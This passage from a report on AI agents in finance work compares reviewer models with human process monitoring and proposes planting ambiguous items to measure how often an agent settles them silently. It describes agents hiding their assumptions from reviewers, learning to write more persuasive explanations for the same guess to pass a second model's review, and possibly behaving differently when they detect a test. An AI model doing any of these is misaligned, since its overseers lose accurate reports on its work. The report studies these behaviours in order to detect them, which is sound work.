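| Both misread the item, so nobody notices | 2.5 | 30 |
| The reviewer exposes a misreading | 47.5 | 20 |
| The reviewer wrongly objects | 47.5 | 20 |
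| Disagreements for a person to settle | 95 | 40 |
| Hours at ten minutes each | 15.8 | 6.7 |

A manager who sees only the number of disagreements would probably prefer the pair on the right. They agree more often and take up less of the staff's time, but 12 times as many errors get through.

Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but it cannot supply a fact that is missing from the file. The limit that Zhao and colleagues proved for a single agent applies to every model that reads the same file.

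A reviewer can still help by listing what would have to be true for the December entry to be correct and checking whether the file contains evidence for each point, rather than judging the entry itself. The physics system of Morgensztern and colleagues works partly in this way. Its reviewing model receives a step and the entries that the step cites, but not the rest of the main agent's reasoning, and tries to confirm the claim independently. For the December bill, such a reviewer could report that the file contains no evidence of delivery, but a person would still have to decide whether the entry is correct.

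A company should be careful about sending the reviewer's objections straight back to the agent. FinBalance's models flagged fewer contradictions when they received software feedback that their figures disagreed. Similarly, an agent that can revise its work until it passes a second model's review might learn to write a better explanation for the same guess.

### Checking items or watching the process

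The Cyprus Mail reported that IDC expects businesses to adopt a human-on-the-loop model, in which staff look for errors, investigate their causes and improve the system that should have prevented them. IDC compared finance teams with software developers, who welcomed AI and then ended up reading large volumes of the code it wrote.

The argument for watching the process is convincing for repeated work. If the agent wrongly treats 150 phones and laptops as expenses every month, correcting them at three minutes each takes 7.5 hours a month. Finding the misread policy and fixing the problem may take two hours, once. IDC's interim brief for Sage found that finance departments first adopt AI for this kind of repetitive, rule-based work that is easy to review, such as reconciliations and recurring close tasks.

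Monitoring the process works badly for the December bill, because it relies on reversed entries, unmatched totals and complaints, and a silent resolution may cause none of these for a year. People have to find errors before they can study the causes, and they will find fewer if they stop opening individual items. The monthly report will then look better whether or not the accounts have improved. Monitoring is also less useful for payments and filings, because learning from a payment to the wrong supplier protects only later payments.

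A firm can reasonably give up checking small, repeated, reversible items and keep approval for the 60 a month that are large or hard to undo. The best argument against approval is that reviewers get tired, but this is much less of a problem with 60 items a month than with 1,200 a day. The firm should also keep the random sample, because without it the people monitoring the process have little to examine.

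IDC advises companies that keep item checks to group related alerts into one incident, reserve prominent warnings for real exceptions and show the AI's output beside the original documents. Grouping alerts and limiting warnings would save reviewers' attention. Showing the output beside the documents makes a wrong amount easy to spot but helps little with ambiguity unless the screen also shows which document is missing.

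### Measuring silent resolution with planted items

A firm can test whether these safeguards work by planting ambiguous items in its own workflow. Hsu and colleagues suggest a similar test for reviewers, in which a bank occasionally inserts a materially wrong proposal, counts how many reviewers catch it, and blocks the action before it takes effect. To measure silent resolution, the planted item should have two defensible readings instead of one clear error.

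The test could run as follows:

1. An experienced accountant takes 60 real items from closed periods and removes or changes the fact that settled each one, such as the delivery date.
2. Two colleagues confirm separately that each item now has at least two reasonable readings with different results.
3. The firm mixes them with 60 similar items that still contain the deciding fact, so that it can also count unnecessary questions.
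4. The agent processes all 120 in a copy of the accounts, or behind a block that stops anything from reaching the real ledger or a bank.
5. Someone records whether the agent asked, flagged its assumption where a reviewer would see it, or did neither.
6. The items it settled silently go to the usual reviewers among their ordinary work.

Suppose the agent silently resolves 24 of the 60 ambiguous items, or 40 per cent. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be between 29 and 53 per cent. If the reviewers question six of the 24, the other 18, or 30 per cent of all the ambiguous items, get through without anyone knowing there was a choice.

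To apply this rate to its real accounts, the firm also needs to know how common ambiguous entries are. An accountant could work through a random sample of 200 real entries from the source documents and mark those with more than one reasonable reading. If ten are ambiguous (5 per cent), a close with 1,000 entries contains about 50 ambiguous ones, and the agent will resolve about 15 of those (50 × 0.3) without flagging them or having a reviewer question them. Some of the 15 will be correct by luck, and some will be too small to matter.

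The preparation would take about 80 hours, at half an hour for each planted item and 15 minutes for each sampled entry, not counting the colleagues' checks. A small firm could start with 20 planted items and accept a rougher estimate. Even if the agent silently resolves none of 60 items, the true rate of silent resolution could be as high as 5 per cent.

The test can mislead in several ways. Obvious gaps in planted items are easier to notice than gaps that occur naturally, and reviewers who know a test is under way will look harder. The agent may also behave differently if the planted items look artificial, so the items should come from real files. The most serious problem is that the accountants who write the items can plant only ambiguities they recognise themselves.

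The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the harness. The harness affects how often agents ask questions, so an agent that did well on the test could do worse after a routine software update, even with the same accounts.
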